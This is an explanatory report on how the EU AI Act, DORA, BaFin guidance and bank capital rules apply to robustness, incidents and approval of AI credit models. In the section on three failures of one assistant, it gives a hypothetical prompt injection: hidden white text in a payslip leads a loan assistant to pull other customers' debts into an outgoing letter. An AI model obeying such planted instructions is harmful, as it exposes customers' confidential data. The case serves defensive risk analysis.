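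The Act regulates whole systems, while most machine-learning research tests only models. A bank's credit-scoring system also includes the data feed, the software that prepares the data, the cut-off and the staff who handle appeals. Suppose the credit bureau starts to record missing debts as zero. The model would treat applicants with unknown debts as debt-free and approve too many of them. A test of the model alone would miss this, because the model itself has not changed. A fragile model can also be part of a robust system if the software reliably passes unusual applications to a person. The law's focus on the system seems right to me, since applicants are affected by the final decision. But a bank that wants to comply will find far more published methods for testing the model than for testing the rest of the system.

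Nolte and colleagues also note that Article 15 requires accuracy without explaining the role of accuracy in measuring robustness, and that it defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". The LendingClub models kept their AUC but lost their calibration, so whether they performed consistently depends on whether a provider has to keep AUC or calibration stable.

Tamponi and colleagues similarly argue, about the planned standards, that a standard covering every industry cannot supply the missing detail, because the relevant changes, metrics and tolerances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, a video filter for children should rarely let a harmful video through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop that wants to catch thieves may also accept many false alarms. When they wrote, the EU had adopted only one international robustness standard, the first part of the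 ISO/IEC 24029 series, the survey of methods.

They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, with separate standards for each field beneath them. Providers would add new methods and lessons to a common repository to keep the guidance current. A standard for consumer credit could then require a replay of a past recession, a test with missing bureau data and a calibration check. Such a standard would answer most of the questions that Article 15 leaves to a bank, but it would take years to write, and the general standard on robustness does not yet exist.

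The best argument for flexible wording is that Article 15 has to cover exam grading, border control and medical devices as well as loans. A single legal limit on lost accuracy would be too strict for some of these uses and too lax for others, and a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* defends a version of this approach, in which the effort required on robustness and other controls depends on how severe and how uncertain the risk is. It draws on the safety regulation principle that risks should be as low as "reasonably practicable". British factories have worked under a similarly open-ended duty for decades.

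Inspectors and courts have had a long time to work out what is reasonably practicable for a factory, and a manager can look up how they treated similar machines. Nobody can do that yet for a loan model under the AI Act. Flexible legal wording is sensible if something more specific supplements it, but so far nothing with legal effect does that for robustness.

In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published practical guides in December 2025, with separate volumes on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, based on a pilot programme with companies. The guides are not binding, and following them gives no presumption of compliance. But a bank can cite them to explain why it chose a particular test, and Spanish authorities, unlike those in other countries, would find it awkward to penalise a Spanish bank for following their own country's advice.

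### Overlap with banking law

Banks already had to check their credit models and protect their computer systems before the AI Act. In 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common rules for bank supervision, compared the Act with banking and payments law and found no significant contradictions. A bank can therefore comply with both sets of rules, but complying with one does not necessarily satisfy the other. The EBA also found overlapping duties for which the Act offers no relief.

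The Act does avoid duplication in some areas. A bank can meet most of the Act's quality management requirements by following the governance rules in financial law, and a bank that deploys a system can meet its monitoring duty in the same way. Banks can also keep the Act's technical documentation and logs with the records that financial law already requires.

Article 15 has no such provision. A bank that has validated its loan model to its supervisor's satisfaction must still show separately that the model is appropriately accurate and robust under the Act. Much of the evidence will be the same, but the requirements differ. Banking law mostly addresses loans the bank should not have made, so a validation report may contain little about good borrowers the model rejected.

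The Digital Omnibus confirmed that software that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This helps a vendor that sells a credit-scoring package, but probably not a bank that builds a model for its own use and never puts it on the market. The Omnibus contains no equivalent provision for DORA, the EU law on the ICT resilience of financial firms. If the bank simulates a failure of its credit bureau feed to comply with DORA, it can use the results as evidence under Article 15, but it still has to show that it complies with each law.

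## The EU Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. According to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, firms must be able to "withstand, respond to and recover from" any disruption or threat involving ICT, the EU's term for computer systems and services. DORA has no requirements specific to AI, but it covers AI systems because they are software. It therefore began applying to the bank's loan model almost three years before Article 15 of the AI Act will apply.

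DORA lists 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and trading venues. A consumer lender without a banking licence is not on the list, although its loan model falls under the AI Act. Duties vary with a firm's size and risk, and some small firms follow simplified rules.

The strictest duties apply to systems that support a "critical or important function", one whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Each firm decides which of its functions qualify. If the bank puts consumer lending in this category, the full set of duties applies to the loan model and its suppliers, while far fewer apply to a tool that only helps staff write presentations.

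### Duties on risk, continuity, incidents and suppliers

A firm's board has final responsibility for ICT risk and must keep its knowledge of the subject up to date. The firm must keep an inventory of its ICT assets, protect them, monitor them for anomalies and review its overall management of ICT risk at least once a year. It must also record, test and approve every change to its ICT systems.

For continuity planning, the firm decides how long each function may be down and how much recent data it may lose. The bank might allow lending to stop for four hours and accept the loss of 15 minutes of data. The firm then needs backups and spare capacity to meet those targets, and it must test its continuity plans every year. The loan model's backup scorecard would belong in these plans.

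Firms must record all ICT-related incidents, which allows them to look for root causes, as the Dutch markets supervisor AFM explains. They report only major ones. The criteria are in a technical standard that the EU adopted under DORA, the European Banking Authority's *Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for the classification of ICT-related incidents*. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and an intruder has gained access that could lead to data losses. Without an intruder, it must affect a critical service and cross at least two thresholds, such as these:

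- It affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical function is down for more than two.
- It costs more than €100,000.
- It affects clients or firms in at least two EU countries.
- It damages or exposes data in a way that harms the firm's business or its compliance with the law.

The firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then submit a fuller report within 72 hours of that notification and a final report about a month later.

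A firm that buys ICT services stays responsible for them. It must assess a supplier before signing, keep a register of all its ICT contracts and consider whether it depends too heavily on one company. For critical functions, the contract must set service levels, give the firm and its supervisor a right to inspect the supplier, and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service. The firm also needs a tested exit strategy.

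DORA lets each member state decide the size of fines for financial firms and sets no EU-wide ceiling like the AI Act's. National supervisors can order a firm to stop a practice, penalise individual board members and, in principle, publish the penalties they impose. They can use these powers when a firm lacks a required plan or test, even if no failure has occurred.

### From yearly tests to hired attackers

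Every firm except the very smallest must have a testing programme and, at least once a year, run appropriate tests on all ICT systems that support critical or important functions. The testers can be employees, but they must be independent of the people whose work they test. The firm must correct the weaknesses they find.

DORA lists the kinds of test a firm might use:

- scans for vulnerabilities, analyses of open-source software and reviews of source code
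- assessments of network security and physical security
- gap analyses, questionnaires and scanning software
- scenario-based, compatibility, performance and end-to-end tests
- penetration tests, in which testers try to break in

The firm chooses among these tests according to its risks. None of them is designed to measure a model's accuracy, and "performance testing" normally means testing speed and capacity. A bank could run its loan model on data from a past recession as a scenario-based test, but no provision in DORA clearly requires this.

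Selected firms, mainly the large and systemically important ones, must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Supervisors can make this more or less frequent for a particular firm. The test proceeds in stages:

1. The firm and the authority agree on which critical functions to test. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the exercise.
2. An outside company studies who might plausibly attack this firm, and how.
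3. The testers turn that research into attack scenarios and carry them out on the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The firm's defenders are not told that the attackers are testers.
4. Afterwards, attackers and defenders go through the attack together. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to correct the weaknesses.
5. The authority confirms that the test followed the rules, which is different from certifying that the firm is secure.

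Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff under certain conditions, but must use outside testers for every third test. If a supplier's systems are in scope, the supplier must take part. Several firms that use the same supplier can share one test of it.

Testing on live systems could disrupt the bank's services, but it is much more realistic than testing on a copy. The attackers can use any route that suits the scenario, including an AI assistant with access to customer files. But they are looking for ways to steal data or stop a service, so they could miss a loan model that badly underestimates defaults.

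### BaFin's guidance on AI

The most detailed official account of how DORA applies to AI is the *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) from BaFin, the German financial supervisor. Dated 18 December, it is aimed mainly at banks and insurers. It is not binding, and BaFin describes it as voluntary help that sets no supervisory expectations and offers no authoritative interpretation of DORA. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) also calls it non-binding, but concludes that AI systems "must be fully embedded" in a firm's existing ICT frameworks. The two statements are compatible because DORA itself requires firms to manage ICT risk.

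BaFin reasons that an AI system is a combination of hardware and software, and therefore a kind of network and information system under DORA. The model inside it is an ICT asset, like any other program. Controls should cover its whole life:

| Stage | Examples of controls |
|---|---|
| Development | Training data from trusted sources; checks of open-source libraries; a record of each model version |
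| Testing | Simulated attacks; stress tests; tests designed for the particular use |
| Operation | Logs of decisions; thresholds that signal misbehaviour; backups of models and data |
| Change | Independent review; documented tests; a way back to the earlier version |
| Retirement | Permanent deletion of the model; removal of access for old accounts |

A program that a loan officer writes with an AI coding assistant is subject to the same rules as one from the IT department. BaFin also warns that ordinary software can unintentionally become an AI system if it starts to call an outside model over the internet. A bank that listed only its official AI projects would miss such software.

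For testing, BaFin suggests simulating data poisoning and adversarial examples, perhaps together with the cloud provider, and running stress tests with heavily altered data distributions. These stress tests are the closest the guidance comes to testing the loan model for a recession, and BaFin says only that they "can be sensible", depending on how critical the system is. The guidance expressly excludes the mathematical model, its data and its validation. BaFin also points out that DORA protects the integrity of data but has no rules on whether data are accurate or representative. A loan model trained only on data from salaried borrowers could therefore satisfy DORA, provided nobody had tampered with the data.

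The advice on exit plans is that a firm should find out, before signing with a cloud provider, in which formats it can export its models, training data and settings. It should also regularly store copies somewhere independent of the provider. BaFin notes that a provider's proprietary features can make leaving slower and more expensive.

An appendix works through a case in which a financial firm gives its staff a language-model assistant for writing texts, e-mails and presentations. BaFin compares three ways of running it:

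- On the firm's own machines, the firm has full control, but it must find skilled staff, keep the software secure and buy enough computing capacity in advance.
- In the firm's own section of a cloud, the data stay within that section. The main risk is dependence on the model's operator, unless the firm runs an open-source model.
- Outside the firm's section of the cloud, which is typical when a firm calls a provider's model or uses an assistant built into office software, the main risk is that confidential data leave with each request. The firm could filter what staff send, limit uploads or restrict the assistant to less sensitive data.

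Using several models from different suppliers reduces dependence, but BaFin accepts that it takes more work to run and maintain them.

### Three failures of one assistant

Suppose the bank's document reader has been expanded into an assistant that copies income figures from payslips into loan files, searches customer records and drafts letters. An outside developer supplies its own model for the assistant and charges the bank for each request. The assistant supports consumer lending, which the bank has classified as critical. It could fail in three ways: (a) the bank loses its supplier, (b) someone manipulates the assistant into leaking data, or (c) the supplier updates the model without notice and its answers get worse.

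| Duty under DORA | (a) Lost supplier | (b) Leaked data | (c) Worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity plan and yearly test | Central | Useful if the bank must switch the assistant off | Useful if the bank notices |
| Exit strategy | Central | Minor | A last resort |
| Access controls and monitoring | Minor | Central | Monitoring helps if it covers quality |
| Control of changes | Applies to the replacement | Applies to the repair | Central, but hard to carry out |
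| Security testing | Minor | Central | Little help |
| Incident reporting | Yes, if the loss is sudden and serious | Yes | Disputable |

**(a) The supplier disappears.** The developer's service stops permanently, and the bank plans to have staff read the payslips instead. If 1,000 applications arrive each day and each takes ten minutes, that is about 167 hours of work a day, or 24 people working seven hours each. A written plan can easily omit where these people will come from, which is a good reason for DORA's yearly test.

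The exit strategy will probably involve another developer's model, because the bank can keep its instructions, settings and test documents but not a model that the supplier never let it download. The new model may misread payslips that the old one read correctly, so the bank should test it before an emergency. Running an open-weight model on its own machines would let the bank avoid losing the model, but would bring the staffing and maintenance problems that BaFin describes.

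A sudden outage is clearly an ICT-related incident. It becomes major if, for example, it stops lending for more than two hours and affects more than 10% of applicants. If the developer had instead announced the closure of the service six months earlier, the lender would probably have no incident to report, but it would have to manage its exit from the service.

**(b) The assistant leaks data.** An applicant uploads a payslip containing a line of white text on a white background. The hidden text tells the assistant to find other customers with the same employer and include their debts in its next letter. The assistant follows the instruction, and the letter goes out. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

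DORA's duties on protection and detection apply directly. BaFin's suggestions include penetration tests, filters, human review of sensitive outputs and strict access rights. Access rights are the most dependable of these, because filters and reviewers will sometimes miss a cleverly worded instruction, but an assistant that can open only the current applicant's file cannot reveal anyone else's debts.

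The leak breaches the confidentiality of data, so it is an incident. It is automatically major if tricking an assistant counts as unauthorised access. It probably does, since the attacker obtained data they had no right to see, although they never logged in. If the leak harms customers' financial interests, the bank must also inform them without undue delay.

**(c) The answers get worse.** On a Sunday night, the developer replaces the model with a version that is better overall but reads year-to-date income as monthly income on some payslips. The share of payslips it misreads rises from 1% to 7%. The system is still running, nobody has broken into it, and no alarm has gone off.

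The duty to test and approve changes seems well suited to cases where a provider changes a model that a bank uses. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)595* defines an ICT asset as software or hardware in the systems "used by the financial entity", so the duty can cover a model the bank does not own. But the bank cannot approve a change it does not know about. BaFin lists unannounced model changes as a difficulty for testing and offers no specific remedy.

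The bank's contract with the developer is the better tool. DORA requires suppliers of critical functions to report developments that might materially affect their ability to meet the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only speed and availability, the developer can argue that it did not have to report a change in accuracy. The bank should therefore include accuracy on its own documents in the service levels and require notice before each update.

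The bank can also run its own check by putting the same 500 payslips through the assistant every morning. It would normally see about five errors, but on the Monday after the update it would see about 35. The yearly test that DORA requires could come 11 months later.

### Is a worse answer an ICT-related incident?

BaFin's *How does DORA define “ICT-related incident”?* (2025) gives the legal definition as an event that the firm did not plan, that compromises "the security of the network and information systems", and that harms the firm's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.

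The silent update meets the first condition because the bank did not plan it, even though the developer did. It also meets the third, because the bank now bases some lending decisions on false incomes. The second condition is harder to establish, because nobody's security has suffered in the ordinary sense of the word.

DORA, however, borrows its definition of security from the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which defines it as the ability of systems to resist events that may compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the systems' services. These events can include floods and faulty updates as well as attacks. Whether a decline in the quality of an AI system's answers qualifies then depends on whether it damages the *integrity* of data or of a service.

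On a narrow reading, a model's wrong answers do not count as incidents. Integrity normally means that data are complete and have not been improperly altered, and a model that misreads a payslip has not altered the data. BaFin's guidance supports this reading by describing hallucinations, a language model's confident false statements, as not directly relevant to ICT risk. If every wrong answer were an incident, a bank would have to record thousands of them.

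The guidance also supports a broader reading. BaFin tells firms to recognise incidents that arise from AI systems so that they can act immediately on "model errors", data loss or performance problems. DORA's definition of digital operational resilience covers the quality of financial services as well as their continuity.

The most convincing distinction is between answers that people read and answers that systems store. If the update only made the assistant's draft letters clumsier, no data would be corrupted and the bank would have no incident. But this assistant writes incomes into loan files, and after the update hundreds of records are false because of a fault in an ICT system, much as if a database error had corrupted them. Neither DORA nor BaFin settles whether this is a loss of integrity, but it looks like one, and a cautious bank would record it as an incident.

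Whether the update counts as an incident would still matter under the thresholds for major incidents. Suppose the extra errors affect 600 of 10,000 applications over five days and cost the bank an average of €200 each in mispriced loans and corrections. The 6% of clients affected is below the 10% threshold, but the problem crosses two other thresholds because it lasted more than 24 hours and cost €120,000. The bank must therefore report the update as a major incident if it counts as an incident at all. Otherwise, the supervisor may never learn of it.

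A loan model that loses accuracy in a recession fits the definition even less, because its software and records are intact. DORA's incident rules would almost certainly not apply to it.

### Oversight of critical providers

DORA also allows European authorities to oversee critical suppliers directly, which partly addresses the FSB's concern about the concentration of suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) lists four criteria that the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, use to designate a supplier as critical. They consider the effect its failure would have on the financial system, the importance of the firms that rely on it, how far firms rely on it directly or through a subcontractor for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

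The authorities began with the registers of contracts that firms must keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They published the first list of critical providers, which has 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. Other companies on the list run data centres or supply specialist financial technology.

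One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each company. It can demand information, inspect premises and issue recommendations, including on how the company rolls out patches and updates. The company may refuse a recommendation if it explains why. According to DORA's preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, the overseer publishes a notice of non-compliance if the explanation is missing or inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can make financial firms suspend or end their use of the company's services.

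The overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. The penalty applies to withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on what the company has done about a recommendation, but not to rejecting the recommendation itself. The threat of losing customers is therefore stronger, though supervisors would hesitate to cut dozens of banks off from a major cloud.

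Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the list gives regulators over American cloud companies. The law gives some grounds for these doubts. A critical provider from outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation, but it can keep running its services from elsewhere. The overseer can inspect a site outside the EU only if the company consents and the country's authorities do not object.

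Specialist AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA allows a supplier to request its own designation, but there is no timetable.

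Oversight already covers part of the AI supply, because many banks use language models through Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The overseer can ask a cloud company how it tests and announces changes to the models it offers. But if another company developed the model, the cloud company may not know why the model's answers changed. Designating the developer would let the overseer ask it directly and recommend, for example, notice before each update. The bank would still need its own tests and exit plan.

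### What supervisors have found since 2025

Many ICT incidents involve suppliers, although the share depends on what is counted. Third parties caused a third of the ICT failures covered by the authorities' first annual report on incidents under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The ECB said that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with outside providers (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). Denis Beau of the Banque de France put the share at 60% for major incidents in France (První zprávy, 2026, *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?*), but his figure includes incidents linked only indirectly to a supplier.

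None of these figures shows how many incidents involved AI. BaFin recommends that firms label such incidents, which would help, but the count would still omit failures that banks never classified as incidents.

The ECB also found that malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents, so the duties on continuity and suppliers have probably been relevant more often so far than the defences against attackers. Supervisors fear that more capable AI will change this. According to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*, on 7 July 2026 the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the banks it supervises directly, asking them to assess their vulnerability to AI-enabled attacks, with action plans due by 31 October. In January, the European authorities had signed an agreement with their British counterparts to co-operate on overseeing critical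 providers.

Faster attacks make it harder for banks to follow DORA's rules on changes to their IT systems. The German banking association, the Bankenverband (2026), warns in a factsheet that firms must prepare to assess and close many new vulnerabilities in a short time, and need solutions for old systems that nobody can patch. Yet a bank is supposed to test each change before making it, and a hurried patch can itself cause an outage. DORA's technical standards allow quicker approval for emergency changes, but a bank that treated every patch as an emergency would have little control over its changes.

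Banks also cannot do much of the patching themselves. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls in December for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The lead overseers can already make recommendations on patching to the 19 companies on their list.

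## Supervisory approval of bank capital models in the EU

EU rules on bank capital require the bank's loan model to be accurate if the bank also uses the model's estimates to calculate how much capital it needs. DORA has no such requirement. To use the estimates this way, the bank needs its supervisor's permission, which the supervisor can refuse, limit or withdraw. Under the AI Act, the bank can launch the same model based on its own assessment.

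### Why banks want to use their own models

Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. A bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, plus buffers. Under the standardised approach, the law fixes the risk weights, and most consumer loans count at 75% of their value. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, the bank estimates how many borrowers will default and how much it will lose on them, and a formula set in law converts these estimates into a risk weight.

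Suppose the bank has €1 billion of consumer loans. At the standard weight it needs €60 million of capital. If its model estimates that 2% of borrowers default each year, and the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, the formula gives a weight of about 58%. The bank then needs only €46 million.

The argument for allowing this is that capital should follow risk. With fixed weights, a careful lender needs as much capital as a careless one. But a bank also saves money by underestimating its risk. If the true default rate were 2.6%, the formula would require about €49 million, so the model's error would leave the bank nearly €3 million short. This conflict of interest is the main reason banks need permission. The EU is also phasing in a floor that, from 2030, will generally stop internal models from reducing a bank's total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standardised figure.

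### How a supervisor can refuse, limit or withdraw permission

The main law is the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013). A bank needs permission for each rating system (a model together with its data, controls and procedures). Under Article 144, the supervisor may grant permission only if it is satisfied that the bank meets the requirements. The ECB makes this decision for the largest euro area banks.

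*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) sets out what supervisors must check. A bank applying for approval for the first time must already have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years. The system must also play an essential role in the bank's lending decisions, which makes it harder to keep a separate model that understates risk just for the capital calculation.

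Permission to use an internal model can come with conditions, limitations or obligations, which the ECB (2026) distinguishes in its guide to internal models. A condition can suspend the permission until the bank has met that condition. A limitation restricts how the bank uses the model, for example by adding a fixed percentage to the model's estimates of default. An obligation sets a deadline for fixing a shortcoming.

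If an approved model stops meeting the requirements, the bank must show that the effect is immaterial or present a plan to correct it. The supervisor judges whether the plan and its timetable are adequate and monitors progress. If the bank is unlikely to comply in time, EU law requires the supervisor to revoke the permission or limit it to the parts that comply. In the example, revocation would raise the bank's capital requirement from €46 million to €60 million. Revocation alone would not stop the bank from using the model to decide on loans, because the permission covers only the calculation of capital.

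### What the bank must demonstrate

*Article 174 Use of models* (2020) requires a statistical model to have "good predictive power" and not to distort capital requirements. Supervisors check most of the main requirements, listed below, in the way the European Commission prescribes.

| Requirement | Article of the Capital Requirements Regulation | What the supervisor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive power | 174 | The bank has chosen metrics and acceptable thresholds, and reports breaches to senior managers |
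| Sound input data | 174 | Sources are reliable, exclusions have reasons, and past borrowers and lending standards resemble today's |
| Validation | 174 and 185 | Independent staff compare predicted and actual defaults at least once a year |
| Human review | 174 | The bank justifies, records and analyses cases in which staff override the model |
| Margin for estimation error | 179 | Estimates are more cautious where data or methods are weak |
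| Stress tests | 177 | The bank tests its capital against severe but plausible recessions at least once a year |

As under the AI Act, the bank sets its own thresholds, but for capital models a supervisor examines them and can withhold permission if they are too lenient. The supervisor can also rerun the bank's estimates or test the model on the bank's data.

The people who validate the loan model must not have designed it, and their pay must not depend on how much the bank lends. The largest banks need a separate validation unit, while a smaller bank may place validators and developers in the same unit if it keeps their work separate. A vendor that builds a model for a bank cannot validate it, but it may help with tests on data pooled from several banks.

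The bank adds the margin for error to its estimates. If it had only a short history of loans to students, for example, it might raise its estimate for those loans from 2% to 2.4%. The bank may not use the margin instead of correcting a known fault.

### A hypothetical back-test

A back-test compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of 5,000 borrowers, or 100, will default within a year, and 130 do.

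If each borrower's default is independent of the others, the standard deviation is

√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9 defaults.

The result is therefore about three standard deviations above the prediction. If the model were accurate, 130 or more defaults would occur only about once in 500 years, so the bank would conclude that its model underestimates risk.

But borrowers share an economy. Suppose 2% is the correct average over many years, while the underlying default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. For 5,000 borrowers, this variation alone has a standard deviation of 30 defaults. Variances add, so the total is

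√(9.9² + 30²) ≈ 31.6 defaults.

Now 130 is less than one standard deviation above the prediction, and a result that high or higher would occur in about one year in six. The legal formula for risk weights assumes an even stronger correlation between defaults on loans like these. With that correlation, 130 or more would occur in about one year in four even if the model were accurate.

As in the earlier test on recession data, adding borrowers does not make up for having few years of data. With 1,300 defaults among 50,000 borrowers, the result would be 9.6 standard deviations above the prediction if defaults were independent, but only about one after allowing for correlation. An average excess of 30 defaults a year among 5,000 borrowers would take about five years to reach two standard deviations, even if the years were independent.

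A bank can also use correlation to excuse a bad model. If unemployment was stable and other lenders' defaults did not rise, a recession cannot explain the extra 30 defaults. Article 185 requires a bank to analyse why defaults fell outside the expected range, and the bank's standards for judging such deviations must take account of business cycles. If defaults stay above the estimates, the bank must raise the estimates. The article does not specify how many years of high defaults require this, so a bank and its supervisor can disagree for some time.

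### Do these tests measure robustness?

Back-tests only partly measure the robustness of capital models, because these models are designed to estimate the long-run average default rate rather than each year's defaults. Supervisors check that the estimates reflect this average. If a group of borrowers defaults at a rate of 1.5% in four years out of five and 4% in the fifth, a recession year, the correct estimate for capital is the average of 2%, although the actual rate differs from it every year. A lender that used 2% to set interest rates would charge too little for the risk in a recession.

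The European Commission wants estimates to be fairly stable so that capital requirements do not swing with the economy. If requirements jumped in every recession, banks might cut lending. The formula accounts for bad years separately by requiring enough capital to cover losses that should be exceeded in only one year in 1,000. Much of the protection against a recession therefore comes from the formula rather than from the model's ability to adapt.

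Other requirements are closer to robustness in the machine-learning sense. For consumer loans, the bank must use records from various economic conditions to show that its model still separates risky borrowers from safe ones. It must check whether past borrowers resemble current ones, which is a test for distribution shift. It must also document situations in which the model may perform worse than expected. If its data come only from a boom, the bank must estimate the long-run default rate in another way and add a margin if the result is unreliable.

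Stress tests check whether a bank would have enough capital in a recession. They usually rely on models to estimate how unemployment would affect defaults. If the models underestimate that effect, the test will understate the losses. The ECB expects results based on machine learning to be plausible and "not overly optimistic", but a bank has few past recessions to compare them with.

The rules barely cover adversarial examples. Supervisors check that the bank protects its systems and data from manipulation, but the ECB does not ask for tests with deliberately altered applications in its section on machine learning. The rules do cover some resilience, since the bank must periodically test its backups and the recovery of its computer systems.

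### What the ECB expects of machine learning

The ECB (2025) clarified its position on machine learning in the July 2025 edition of its guide. The June 2026 edition removed only material on how much customers will draw from their unused credit, so the section on machine learning remains. The guide explains how the ECB interprets existing law and does not add to it.

The ECB defines machine learning loosely, as techniques that may have many parameters, represent highly non-linear relationships or need large amounts of data. The definition excludes logistic regression, the usual method for credit scoring. The ECB's expectations rise with a model's complexity and with how central machine learning is to it, so a model that uses machine learning only to help clean data faces fewer demands than one that uses it to set the default estimates.

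A bank should avoid complexity in a model unless it can justify it by better performance or better decisions. Its validators should examine whether the results depend on the chosen settings or on randomness in training. This check would have exposed the problem in Tan's mortgage study, in which the benefit of a new feature during the crisis varied with the random seed. Validators should also pay particular attention to data from outside the training sample and from other periods.

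The guide warns that using the same data twice can make banks underestimate the risk of their safer borrowers. Banks commonly train a model to rank borrowers, sort the same borrowers into grades by their scores, and then calculate each grade's default rate. A flexible model partly memorises who defaulted, so it places too many of the known defaulters in the risky grades. The default rates in the safe grades are then lower than they will be for new borrowers. In a hypothetical case, a safe grade has a default rate of 0.3% in the training data and 0.8% among new borrowers. The ECB expects banks to assess and address this bias.

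The law requires default estimates to be plausible and intuitive. Where the link between inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the bank should use tools that show how much each input matters overall and how the key inputs affected each prediction. Underwriters should look at this explanation before deciding whether to override a rating. Many overrides, or poor reasons for them, suggest that the model may be faulty. The explanation tools can also be wrong, so validators should review them at least once a year.

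The ECB does not prohibit models that retrain themselves, but a bank must justify using one and monitor how its outputs change. The bank should block any automatic update that would need the ECB's approval or prior notification. It should also watch for small updates that add up to a material change. For example, if each monthly update moves 1% of borrowers to a different grade, up to 12% could have moved after a year, even though no single update looks important.

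A bank that switches from a largely traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning should generally treat the switch as a material change, which requires the ECB's approval.

### On-site investigations and faster approvals

In an on-site investigation, supervisors read the model's documentation and validation reports and interview staff and managers. They may also repeat the bank's calculations. The bank can comment before the ECB decides. The ECB (2026) is updating its guide to these investigations and expects to publish the new version by the end of 2026.

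The largest round of supervisory checks was the Targeted Review of Internal Models, from 2016 to 2021. It involved 200 investigations at 65 banks and raised their capital requirements by adding about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets. The banks could keep using most of the models, but many had to correct them or accept limitations.

In 2025 the ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations (ECB (2026)). Banks' requests for approval triggered more than 90% of them, including requests to change models in response to earlier findings. Supervisors therefore spent most of this effort on models that banks wanted to introduce or change, and had less time to check whether approved models were getting worse.

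Since 1 October 2026 the ECB has let banks use most materially changed credit models shortly after they submit a complete application. The bank's internal control function must credibly confirm that the model complies. If the change lowers risk weights, a floor keeps them at or above 98% of their current level until the ECB has investigated on site. For a material extension, such as using an approved model for another group of loans, the floor is 100%.

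In the earlier example, suppose a new model would reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets from €580 million to €500 million. The bank would eventually need €6.4 million less capital. Until the investigation, the floor limits this reduction to about €0.9 million, so the bank has little to gain from rushing to introduce a model that is too optimistic. But the floor does not help if the old estimates were already too low.

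The reform makes approval somewhat less strict, because a bank can now use some changed models before supervisors have examined them closely. The ECB wants to direct more investigations at models that give unusual results or may be weak in a changing economy. This could do more for robustness than examining every change in advance, if the ECB uses the time it saves this way. The ECB can still require a full investigation first in sensitive cases, but it has not specified in its announcement whether a bank's first machine-learning model counts as one.

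### Has strict approval kept complex models out?

In November 2021 the European Banking Authority asked for views on machine learning in internal ratings-based (IRB) models. The French Banking Federation's *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* reported that its members did not use sophisticated machine learning in these models because they found it difficult to interpret and implement, and were unsure whether regulators would accept it. One member was considering a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict which defaulted borrowers would recover, because simpler methods had performed poorly.

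Approval was still possible. Another industry reply, also titled *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models*, described a machine-learning component in an approved rating system for companies, and a model that assessed the text of large companies' annual reports. Banks also used machine learning to select variables and to check simpler models. The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) likewise describes the use as selective. Using machine learning to check a simpler model is a sensible compromise, because if a complex model predicts 3% defaults where the approved one predicts 2%, validators know which estimates to examine.

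GBIC, which represents the German banking industry, objected to the assumption that machine learning is inherently more complex than traditional methods, arguing that complexity depends on the application. This is a fair point, since a decision tree with ten branches can be easier to follow than a regression with hundreds of variables. The ECB partly addresses this objection by scaling its expectations, but its definition still treats machine-learning models as highly complex and hard to explain.

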